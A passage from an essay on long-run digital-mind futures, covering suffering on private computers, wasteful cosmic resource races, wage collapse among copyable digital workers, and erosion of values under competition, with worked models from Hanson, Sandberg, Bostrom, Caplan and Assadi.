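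Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. A system can have these traits without being conscious, so his estimate doesn't show how many minds could suffer. In his median case, most of the systems are consumer products like virtual friends. But his average across all scenarios depends heavily on unlikely ones with enormous numbers of systems, where the main groups are participants in simulations and replacements for white-collar workers. An owner has little commercial reason to please participants in a simulation, so they are likely victims of indifference.

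### Does the suffering outweigh the good?

Some people who accept that unsupervised computing power would allow horrific abuse still expect deliberate cruelty to cause only a small part of future suffering. This seems plausible, since farming causes much more suffering than animal torture does. But it weakens the case for a ban on torture more than the case for limits in general. If most of the suffering comes from experiments, simulations and careless design, a ban on torture would not cover it.

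*A crux against AI sentience work for long term future* predicts that people will solve almost every important problem within a few million years, after which only a very small fraction of all intelligence might be doing practical work. That would greatly reduce suffering among digital workers. It would also leave owners with immense amounts of spare computing power, so a lot would depend on what they did with it for pleasure.

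Another reply is that digital minds may never be conscious, because consciousness might require living tissue or depend on something other than computation. Many participants in the survey instead linked experience to the way a system's parts function together. One argument for this link is that if engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, the person would keep thinking and behaving normally, and it would be odd for experience to disappear along the way. The argument is suggestive, but it provides little evidence about whether AI systems that work very differently from brains could be conscious.

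If no computer can be conscious, there is no digital suffering to prevent, though extortion could still work if the target believes that the victim can feel. Doubt about consciousness weakens the argument much less, because halving the probability only halves the expected suffering, while other estimates in this debate vary by factors of thousands or more. Doubt may also increase the suffering, since owners who think their programs feel nothing have no reason to treat them well.

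Suppose that digital minds can suffer and that some will. Whether the future is bad overall then depends on how suffering weighs against happiness. Let *f* be the fraction of computing power spent on tormented minds, with the rest spent on good lives. Let *k* be the intensity of the torment relative to the happiness of the good lives, and *w* the moral weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. The suffering outweighs the happiness if *wkf* > 1 − *f*.

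With one cruel owner in a million, *f* is 10^-6. If torment is a thousand times as intense as ordinary happiness, so that *k* is 1,000, suffering outweighs happiness only for someone who gives it about a thousand times as much weight. Some people expect designers to create bliss as intense as the worst pain, which would make *k* 1 and raise the required weight to about a million. Indifference could make *f* much larger. If 1% of computing power ran minds in torment and *k* were 1,000, the future would be bad even for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally.

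Some ethical views give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering. On such a view, no amount of happiness can make up for that suffering, so a single tormented mind is enough to make the future bad on balance, whatever the result of the energy calculation. But the present world is also bad by this standard, so the view gives no reason to single out private computing power as what makes the future bad.

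Someone can want a global limit without thinking that suffering outweighs everything good. If 10,000 cruel owners each had a football field of solar panels in full sun, together they could torment 700 million minds at a time, and a person who expected a wonderful future overall might still want to stop them. How much that person should sacrifice to do so depends on how heavily they weigh suffering against happiness. In the example where *f* is 10^-6 and *k* is 1,000, the suffering cancels out about a thousandth of the future's value for someone who weighs the two equally. For that person, a limit that prevented all of the suffering would be worth having only if it sacrificed less than that. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight could accept a limit that sacrificed almost a tenth of the future's value.

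## Races that waste shared resources

Agents can waste shared resources without being cruel or indifferent, whereas suffering on private computers requires an owner who is one or the other. If distant stars belong to whoever reaches them first, each group that wants them has a reason to spend matter and energy to get there sooner, even when every group would end up with more if they all went slowly. A future economy of digital minds would run on the same matter and energy, so a race for computing power also uses up resources that computing needs.

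### Hanson's colonists

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models where such a race might lead. Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but he thought the model might also describe what humanity's descendants will do.

Space in the model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which uses local resources to launch more seeds. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how fast its seeds fly, how well to shield them against dust and cosmic rays, and how far they travel before landing. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but they leave later. Faster or better-shielded seeds take more resources to make, so the colony can launch fewer of them.

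Suppose a colony has resources *R* left after building its launcher, and each seed takes *C* to build. It can launch *R*/*C* seeds. If one in *A* seeds survives the flight, the number of survivors is *G* = *R*/(*CA*). The lineage's average speed is the distance of one flight divided by the time between landings, including the time spent growing.

If colonies at the frontier each produce three surviving seeds, a lineage that launches a little earlier, or builds faster seeds, can accept fewer survivors and still grow. It then reaches the empty oases first. Others can overtake it in the same way until *G* falls to 1, the lowest value at which a lineage can sustain itself. The frontier then moves at the highest average speed that colonists can maintain. A colony there might launch a million seeds, of which only one, on average, would survive to found another colony.

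This result can occur even if nobody wants it. Suppose two lineages leave the same star. The thrifty one keeps most of each star's resources for its inhabitants and averages half the speed of light. The hasty one uses whatever it can extract quickly and travels 1% faster on average. By the time the thrifty lineage has travelled a million light-years, the hasty one is 10,000 light-years ahead and has taken the best resources along the way.

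This outcome follows from several assumptions. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on them, and the expansion must last long enough for selection to work. The other assumptions are that technology has stopped improving, that nothing travels faster than light and, most importantly, that nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

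Even on these assumptions, the colonists leave some resources unused. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Taking a star apart might bring too slow a return for anyone trying to keep up with the frontier. Slower colonists could later use what remains, though Hanson says he did not consider this possibility carefully. So the model supports the claim that a race would ruin the most convenient resources, but it does not estimate the share of all resources lost.

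### The price of going faster

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates how much of its mass a civilisation would have to burn to send probes at a given speed, assuming it could convert matter into energy perfectly. If it turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and burns the rest to accelerate them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Burning half the mass gives 87% of light speed, and burning nine-tenths gives 99.5%.

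The probes must also carry fuel to stop. With an ideal rocket, a probe needs 3.7 times the mass of its payload at the lower speed and 19.9 times at the higher. Out of every 100 tonnes at the start, about 13 tonnes of payload would arrive at the lower speed and half a tonne at the higher. Going 15% faster cuts the payload delivered by a factor of about 27.

This makes a race seem very wasteful, but there are limits to how fast anyone can go. Collisions with dust and gas set a maximum safe speed, and once both sides have reached it, burning more mass gains them nothing. Sending probes also takes few resources compared with what they claim. Sandberg cites earlier work in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. Such long flights involve few generations, so selection has less opportunity to favour haste than over Hanson's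 many short hops. Rivals could still choose to race even if selection doesn't favour it.

How much rival groups spend on racing may depend on how evenly matched they are, with close rivals having the most reason to spend. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to all the same destinations and take everything. A group that is visibly outmatched therefore has little reason to race, though it might launch in secret or gamble on risky probes.

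### A contest for a prize

Economists have a standard model of such spending, the rent-seeking contest, in which rivals spend resources to capture wealth without creating any. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their spending back.

If one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. The best choice of *x* satisfies *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together the rivals therefore spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

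| Number of rivals | Total spending | Expected gain for each | Gain for each from an equal split without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of *V* | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

Two rivals waste half the prize, and ten waste 90% of it. Each rival is doing the best it can given what the others spend, so any rival that stopped alone would be worse off.

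The contest is an illustration and differs from Hanson's model. His colonists are not spending resources for a chance at a single prize, and selection can push them to burn resources even if none of them calculates anything. The percentages also depend on how the winner is decided. If a speed limit or a known difference in strength made extra spending useless, the loss could be much smaller.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

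A civilisation that already owns its stars can still waste them by how it computes. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat.

- At 300 K, about room temperature: 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
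- At 3 K, about the temperature of the radiation that fills space today: 2.9 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

The same energy can therefore erase a hundred times as many bits at 3 K. In principle, a computer can avoid using this energy by performing only reversible operations, which erase nothing. But any real computer makes errors and has to erase bits to correct them.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a patient civilisation should gather resources and wait, because computation will take less energy as the universe cools. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools towards a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, which it will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the Earth's mass alone could eventually power more computation than burning the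 whole observable universe would today.

They expect the practical gain to be smaller. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, so further cooling helps less. The background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and waiting until then would still multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million.

If this is right, burning a star's resources in a race today destroys vastly more computation than it seems to. Waiting would also require much control. Sandberg and colleagues treat the waiting civilisation as a singleton, and suggest that it leave machines behind to stop its own members from starting early and newcomers from using up its territory. Their argument could support a very strict global limit, under which almost nobody would be allowed to compute for billions of years.

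Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument gets the physics wrong. A computer needs negentropy to erase errors. Negentropy is the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become with the same energy. A hot tank beside a cold one has negentropy, so an engine running between them can erase bits and push the resulting disorder into the colder tank. Two tanks at the same temperature have no negentropy. Each bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, regardless of the temperature of the sky.

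The waiting argument assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, but the universe is full of matter that can absorb it, so a civilisation loses nothing by using this negentropy now. Waiting helps only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to a single temperature. The only remaining source of negentropy is then the temperature difference between its warm matter and the cooling sky. The civilisation gets far more from this difference by waiting until the sky is coldest than by drawing on it continually, which yields almost nothing after the first draw. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even this benefit would remain in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

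The reply seems to defeat the case for leaving today's resources idle, and Sandberg confirmed that its summary of the original argument was fair. Some reasons for restraint remain. Negentropy that a civilisation burns for speed is gone for good, whether or not it would have been worth more later. There is also a reason to compute slowly. *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson's blog post about the dispute, explains that the negentropy cost of an operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. Halving a computer's speed would then nearly double the number of operations that a fixed store could support. (Running too slowly has its own cost, because errors build up in the meantime.)

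Competition may make slow computing hard to sustain. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg notes that the agent who reacts fastest in finance can sometimes take the whole gain, which gives everyone a reason to speed up even when doing so has downsides. If two digital traders both double their speed, neither gains an advantage, but each operation uses about twice as much negentropy. A race can therefore waste computing power even when nobody is trying to seize territory.

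The reply also gives a reason to think one kind of race is more likely. A civilisation could use even inert matter to build containers that trap some of today's background radiation, then exploit the temperature difference as the rest of the sky cools. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling gives a civilisation an additional incentive to control as much of the universe as possible.

### Why racers have reason to agree

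One philosopher who works on long-run competition distinguishes races that leave every participant worse off from conflicts in which one side wants what the others are trying to prevent. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy minds and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips disagree about how to use it, but neither wants to use up half of it in a race to claim it, so both would gain from an agreement to divide it and go slowly.

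For this reason, waste is the weakest argument for a supreme authority. Unlike a ban on torture, which must bind unwilling sadists, an agreement not to race only prevents waste that the racers would rather avoid. In the contest with ten rivals, an equal split raises each one's expected gain from 1% of the prize to 10%. Because all the parties prefer this outcome, enforcement would be needed only to deter cheating, if at all.

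They also have plenty of time to negotiate. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. They would therefore lose very little by negotiating for a century, provided nobody launched in the meantime.

But each rival can prefer an agreement to a race and still hope to stay out of the agreement while the others sign. If nine of the ten rivals sign and act as one, while the tenth refuses, the contest has two sides, which together waste half the prize. The holdout expects to gain 25% of the prize, compared with 10% if it signed. The nine share another 25%, or just under 3% each. They could threaten to cancel the agreement unless everyone joins, but the threat is weak because returning to the ten-way race would cut their own gains to 1% each. They would need to impose some other penalty, such as refusing to trade,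 that reduces the holdout's gain by more than 15% of the prize.

This calculation probably overstates the appeal of holding out, because in it one rival competes on equal terms with nine. If the richer side can win every destination by sending faster probes, a coalition with nine-tenths of the resources could leave the holdout with nothing. The coalition would only need to be strong enough to beat one rival, which takes much less strength than beating all its members combined.

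### Cheats, newcomers and burners

Parties who cannot commit themselves are a harder problem, because each may want to go slowly but launch anyway for fear that another will launch first. An agreement becomes much harder to enforce once probes are in flight. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email from March 1998, Hanson argued that property rights would slow the frontier, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead of it would then rise roughly exponentially with their lead. A cheat already travelling at the maximum safe speed might be impossible to overtake.

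The parties therefore need to settle the important terms before launch. Sandberg and colleagues think these terms could hold even after colonies lose contact, especially if the terms are partly self-enforcing. For instance, rivals might inspect one another's probes and build them to settle only their assigned stars. If the rivals could not trust any inspection, the case for an outside enforcer would be stronger, although that enforcer would still only need to stop individual cheats.

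An agreement to share resources also has to deal with newcomers, who never signed it. Among digital minds, these might be copies of existing parties. Giving every newcomer an equal share would let a party multiply its holdings by copying itself, but newcomers who get nothing may have little reason to respect the agreement. One solution is to require whoever creates new minds to provide for them out of its own share. This would remove the incentive to create minds in order to claim more, but it would require some control over copying.

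Alien civilisations could be newcomers too, and no agreement on Earth would bind them. In another email that month, Hanson argued that even a well-coordinated region would fear falling behind its neighbours. His correspondent Wei Dai suggested that only the borders would need to race, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last, but said that someone would need to work out a model to be sure. If Dai is right, the waste could be modest, since the outer 1% of a spherical region's radius contains only about 3% of its volume. A singleton on Earth would not remove the pressure to race, because it could meet another singleton and race against it.

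Agreement fails most clearly with agents that value consuming resources for its own sake, such as power-maximising agents, which value growth in the same way. An ordinary rival gains from peace because it keeps the resources it would have used in the contest. But if an agent enjoys using resources as much as winning the prize, keeping them is no gain, so the others have less to offer it.

Some destructive agents might still bargain. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and meets another that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first would want to destroy the second's resources even if this harmed its own future, but it might stop if the second gave up its plan. An agent that wants to burn as much as possible might accept a share of the resources to burn. If it took a tenth and the other nine parties kept theirs, the loss would be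 10%, compared with 90% in the ten-way race. But a strong agent might refuse if it expected to burn more by fighting, and the others would then have to stop it by force.

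## Exploitation of digital workers who can be copied

A lawyer's pay depends partly on how long it takes to train another lawyer. When demand rises, law schools need years to meet it, and in the meantime practising lawyers can charge more. A digital lawyer could copy itself in minutes, which would remove the delay and much of what keeps wages above the cost of living. This kind of poverty can arise even if no employer is cruel. It is also harder to end by agreement than a race, because customers gain from low wages.

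### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would have none of these. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan. She therefore keeps accepting offers until wages fall to her minimum. Wages would fall about as far even if most emulations refused, as long as a few accepted and could not conspire to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

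Suppose a digital lawyer costs one dollar an hour to run, including hardware and energy, and some capable digital lawyers will work for that amount. At first there are 1,000 digital lawyers, each earning $32 an hour. Customers buy the most valuable advice first, so extra advice is worth less to them. Assume the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Lawyers | Hourly wage | Total wages left after upkeep, per hour | Customers' gain, per hour |
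|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $32 | $31,000 | $32,000 |
| 4,000 | $16 | $60,000 | $64,000 |
| 16,000 | $8 | $112,000 | $128,000 |
| 64,000 | $4 | $192,000 | $256,000 |
| 256,000 | $2 | $256,000 | $512,000 |
| 1,024,000 | $1 | $0 | $1,024,000 |

Customers gain the difference between what the work is worth to them and what they pay. A free copy with no debts keeps whatever it earns beyond its upkeep. If copies compete for loans by promising larger repayments, lenders get most of that money. An owner would take all of it. Once there are about a million lawyers, their earnings only cover upkeep, and customers get the whole surplus.

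A family of copied lawyers that controlled its own size would stop at 256,000 copies, where its total surplus is largest. Hanson expects some families to centralise decisions about copying to control prices. This only works if no other family has equally good lawyers.

The example also assumes that factories can keep supplying hardware at the same price. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that if minds have to bid for processor time, those who barely prefer running to death will offer everything they earn. If there were only 64,000 computers, an hour's work would be worth $4, and bidding would raise the rent until upkeep was also $4. The workers would still have nothing left, and the hardware's owners would collect the $192,000. A cap on hardware alone would enrich its owners, but a cap on the number of copies could raise workers' pay.

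Human workers would face the same competition. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if the supply of labour grows much faster than other capital, each extra worker adds less to output. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise, because machines do only the jobs that suit them best and make human work more productive, and fall only later, as machines take over most jobs. People who own capital could still live well. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, reports that he and Hanson nearly agreed that humans would consume far more than they need to survive while machines earned only their upkeep.

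Training adds little to a copied worker's wage. Hanson told io9, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that each worker's pay must cover its hardware, its share of the training costs, and whatever extra it takes to attract a competitor. If training one lawyer costs $1 million and the lawyer is copied a million times, each copy has to earn back only a dollar over its career. Talent would no longer raise pay much either. Econlib quotes a passage from Hanson's book explaining that even the most skilled emulations could be as plentiful as any others, so employers might hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

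*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) studies an economy run by brain emulations. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and researchers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Bayesian Investor (2016) asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and takes Hanson to be hinting at 50%. If upkeep were a dollar an hour, a worker would have fifty cents an hour left to spend freely at the higher wage and one cent at the lower.

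### Life at subsistence

Hanson doesn't think such lives would be miserable. His emulations work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, but they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or physical pain. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, which cost little compared with running a mind. Old workers can retire by running at a slower speed. According to a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, poverty carries less of the shame of low status than it does in a rich society, because most emulations are poor. Employers would copy unusually able people who like to work, and Hanson thinks productive people tend to be happier.

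Many workers in Hanson's book are temporary copies that start in the morning and end when the task is done. A copy that works eight hours and stops uses a third of the hardware of one that works eight hours and rests for sixteen. Hanson expects emulations to think of the ending as forgetting a day rather than dying, but someone who thinks each copy is a separate person could see billions of deaths.

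Caplan objects that employers might use the pain that Hanson says they could avoid. Hanson answers that torture is rare in advanced workplaces because it motivates people badly. But Caplan points out that workers today can quit, so an employer who hurt them would lose them. In a further exchange with Hanson for Econlib (2016), he gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution, could not flee, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson replies that slaves have not been known for high productivity, and that threats of pain seem useful mainly for routine physical work.

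Caplan also explains why slave owners often used rewards as well as punishments. An owner who doesn't know how much each worker can produce will set some quotas too high and punish workers who couldn't have met them. An owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill 90% of the workforce. An employer using copies of a few well-known people would know almost exactly what each could produce, and could set threats to match.

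The Soviet example is weak evidence that terror alone works, since Stalin also gave leading physicists honours, money and houses. But employers of digital minds could test this by threatening half of a group of identical copies and comparing the results. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that someone might combine torture with repeated trials of this kind to change emulations' values, though he suspected it would be unnecessary. Market pressure would discourage employers from using pain if it did not help, but would spread the practice if it did, wherever workers could not leave.

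### Minds that do nothing but work

When the wage equals upkeep, a digital worker can't afford any running time that doesn't pay for itself. A worker that earns $1.05 per hour of work and costs $1 an hour to run can survive by working all the time. If it spends a tenth of its time on jokes and music that do nothing for its productivity, it earns only 94.5 cents per hour of running time and goes bankrupt.

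*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two possible results of this pressure. In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to separate the parts of emulated minds and connect parts from different people. An emulation that needs to do its accounts rents a specialised arithmetic module. It then hires a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to make its decisions. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be complex and highly productive systems everywhere but nobody conscious to benefit from them.

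In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games and art may once have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but the fittest workers of the future might do only repetitive drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom doubts that we can count on play surviving as a way of showing off, as it partly does among humans. A lot of animal display serves to attract mates, which copying makes unnecessary, and an auditor could check a worker's abilities more easily than an employer could infer them from such displays.

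Only the second scenario clearly involves exploitation, because the first ends with nobody to exploit. Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition will preserve what we value, but he doesn't predict either scenario. Modules might work best in bundles about as complex as a human mind, in which case outsourcing would stop early.

If competition leads this way, Bostrom thinks trying to keep such minds from arising would fail, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. He argues that only a singleton could do this. A local power with such a tax would be less productive than rivals without it, so selection would act on powers instead of individuals. The power with the tax would either become marginal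 or abandon the tax, perhaps long before its rivals overtook it.

This argument strongly supports taxing every important power, but it gives weaker support for a supreme agency. If every power able to compete imposed the same tax, none would be at a competitive disadvantage, even if together they could repeal it. Bostrom's further reason for a singleton is that the arrangement must prevent internal changes from overthrowing it. But his broad sense of "singleton" includes a stable alliance of leading powers, so his conclusion allows more arrangements than it seems to. He also warns that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent.

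Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to these problems in a chapter on multipolar outcomes. He compares human workers with horses, which lost most of their jobs to machines, though humans, unlike horses, can own capital. Bostrom is unsure whether the most efficient digital workers would enjoy their lives. He also thinks a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. One power might pull ahead during a later technological change, groups of copies with shared goals might outgrow everyone else, or the powers might unite by treaty, if they could enforce it.

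### Voting, welfare and reproduction

A welfare state would ordinarily deal with poverty. Suppose one guarantees $96 a day to each of a million residents, and a digital resident costs $24 a day to run, at a dollar an hour. Copying pays as long as the stipend is above $24, even if the copies never find work. If the budget stays the same, three million new copies reduce the stipend to $24, which may be less than a human needs for food and rent.

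Shulman and Bostrom point out that dividing the money by benefit instead of equally would be even worse for humans, because digital minds could be much cheaper to keep alive. Economic growth cannot solve the problem for long. Bostrom notes in his 2004 essay that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of time, while a population of copies can grow exponentially.

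Equal votes are just as vulnerable to copying. In an electorate of a million, a party with 400,000 supporters could win by creating 200,001 copies of them. Running the copies for polling day would cost about $4.8 million. The new majority would control welfare spending and the rules of property.

A society that gives digital minds equal status probably has to restrict either their reproduction or what their copies can claim. Such restrictions sound discriminatory, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest considering how we would treat humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would surely limit how fast they did it, or at least require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies. The same rules would then be fair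 for digital minds.

Vote-sharing seems easy to adopt locally because it costs employers nothing, whereas a bond makes every new worker more expensive. Copying can also create more residents than a state can protect. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, treats this as a reason to constrain the creation of minds, because they may be cheap to copy but not to protect.

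### Four wrongs and local law

People who call digital work exploitative may be objecting to workers being paid little, being owned, being designed to be willing to serve, or not being allowed to leave. Whether the world needs a common rule depends on which of these practices one jurisdiction can ban without becoming less competitive than others.

How far a strict law sets a jurisdiction back also depends on how fast the world is growing. Suppose two jurisdictions start out equal, but one has stricter laws that make it grow 10% more slowly. If the lax one doubles its output every month, as Hanson thinks possible, the strict one has 30% of their combined output after a year and less than 2% after five. Caplan finds monthly doubling absurd and would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. If the lax jurisdiction grew at 3% a year and the strict one at 2.7%, the strict one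 would still have 43% after a century. Its citizens might not mind a smaller share, since they would be richer than before in either case, but a share of 2% might not be enough to defend what they have.

Low pay is the hardest of the four to forbid locally. Most digital workers could do their jobs from anywhere, so if one jurisdiction set a minimum wage of $3 while others paid $1, customers would buy elsewhere. Hanson also expects employers to evade such laws by secretly running copies of themselves, which only draconian enforcement might stop. A tax on land would work better, because land cannot be moved, and the state could pay the proceeds to workers without making their labour more expensive. But the payments would attract new copies, just as the stipend did, so the state would have to limit who could claim them.

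Ownership is easier to forbid. An owner's profit is what the worker produces minus upkeep, so little profit remains once wages fall to subsistence. Hanson argues that this removes most of the incentive for slavery. Banning it may even bring a gain, since he thinks minds held as property would be more likely to revolt. But in the example above, an owner makes $31 an hour before the copying starts, so an early ban would be costly. A thief who steals a trained mind also avoids paying for the training. And if Caplan is right about terror, an owner could get more work out of an enslaved copy of a mind than an employer could get out of a free one.

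Freeing the workers would not make them richer. A free worker who earns a dollar and spends it on hardware is as poor as a slave whose owner pays the same amount for hardware, although the free worker may be able to refuse some kinds of treatment.

Of the wrongs that might be done to digital workers, designing them to be willing is the one people are most likely to dispute. Commenters on Overcoming Bias discuss a person who, for some natural reason, wants only to clean houses for almost no pay. One commenter thinks that letting this person do so would not be slavery and that forbidding it might be cruel, but is less sure that anyone should deliberately create such a person. If digital cleaners really enjoyed their work, their enjoyment would be a good answer to the claim that they were miserable. It would be a weaker answer to the claim that their makers wronged them, because the makers chose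 the preferences behind that enjoyment.

Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing a digital mind's preferences and engineering a child's. A programmer may have no natural default to leave alone, and so has to choose some preferences. The programmer might also avoid the inner conflict that an implanted desire could cause in a human. These differences seem a fair defence of making minds that like their work, but they do less to defend making minds that would accept any treatment, since a programmer who has to choose preferences could include a wish to be treated well.

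A local ban on designing digital workers to be willing would be easy to evade, because employers could select people who are already willing and copy them. Hanson expects investors to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values and lend them money for copies. Caplan thinks this selection would make most emulations copies of humble workaholics. To prevent this, a jurisdiction would have to forbid employers from preferring keen volunteers, and it would still face competition from willing workers abroad.

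Denial of exit may be the most important of the four, since Caplan's case for terror depends on it. A right to resign is not enough, because a worker without savings could not pay for hardware after leaving its job and would stop existing. Hanson's slow retirement would give it another option. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would need about a tenth of a cent of hardware an hour, or $8.76 a year, ignoring the cost of memory. At 3% interest, $292 would support it indefinitely. Spread over ten years of continuous running, that would add a third of a cent to an hourly cost of one dollar.

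One jurisdiction could easily afford to guarantee retirement for long-lived workers. But a copy that runs for only eight hours uses $8 of hardware, and guaranteeing it the same retirement would make it more than thirty times as expensive to use. (The guarantee would be much cheaper if interest rates were much higher in a fast-growing economy.) Employers of short-lived copies, which do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, would therefore have a strong reason to move to places without the guarantee.

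Local labour laws have survived competition before. In 1847 Britain limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, and it remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth for more than seventy years. Factories cannot move quickly, skilled workers are scarce, and a rested worker may produce more per hour. But such protection has limits even among humans. In the twentieth century much of the American textile industry left New England for southern states with lower wages and weaker labour laws.

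Digital workers would lack most of these protections, because an employer could send an exact copy of its best worker to a laxer jurisdiction within minutes. American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, and a country with a large market could similarly ban the work of minds that have no right to leave. It would be hard to find out who had done the work, since a legal contract reads the same whether or not the mind that drafted it was free to quit.

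## Whether good values can survive competition without a global limit

A jurisdiction with strict labour laws is at risk if places without them grow faster. So is any practice that people value but that makes them weaker competitors, such as leisure, honesty or care for those who cannot work. If the stronger competitors keep winning, the world may end up organised around whatever helps them win. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

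Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more diseases, and he thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen, but Stone Age societies had no way to coordinate across the world.

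Competition does not always lead to an evolutionary future. If a society deliberately lets firms compete for customers, the results are part of a future it chose. The same is true of a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since evolution largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. The worry is value erosion, the lasting loss of worthwhile things because competition selects against them.

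Recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive, yet they survive. He gives two reasons why the freedom to make such choices might not last. Incomes are now far above subsistence, so people can afford to act on their values, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes too quickly for any one practice to displace all the others before conditions change again. If invention slowed, the most competitive practice would have time to displace the rest.

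### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win but do harm. Independent powers could agree to avoid those practices, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least:

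P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures. If the three probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound would be 0.21. A 20% chance that extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first would reduce it to about 0.17.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
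|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. This seems a little too strong, because being 80% confident of each condition brings the bound below 1% (last row). But the second and third figures are conditional, so that person must still be 80% confident of strong coordination after learning that there will be no world government, and 80% confident of a defensive advantage after learning that coordination has failed too.

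The conditions also affect one another. A strong defensive advantage makes it harder to conquer the world, so the absence of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong. Treating the three conditions as independent will probably make the last figure too high.

The formula does not show how bad an evolutionary future would be, or that a limit on computing power would prevent one. It also has to be adjusted to test premise 2, the claim that milder remedies than a global limit will fail. A global limit short of a singleton is itself a form of strong multilateral coordination, which the formula already counts as a possible way of avoiding an evolutionary future. Estimating the risk without any such remedy means assuming that the first two conditions fail and considering only the third. With the illustrative figures, the chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 50%.

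All of this assumes that values cannot survive competition unless one of the three conditions holds. Some writers think they can.

### Competing now and spending later

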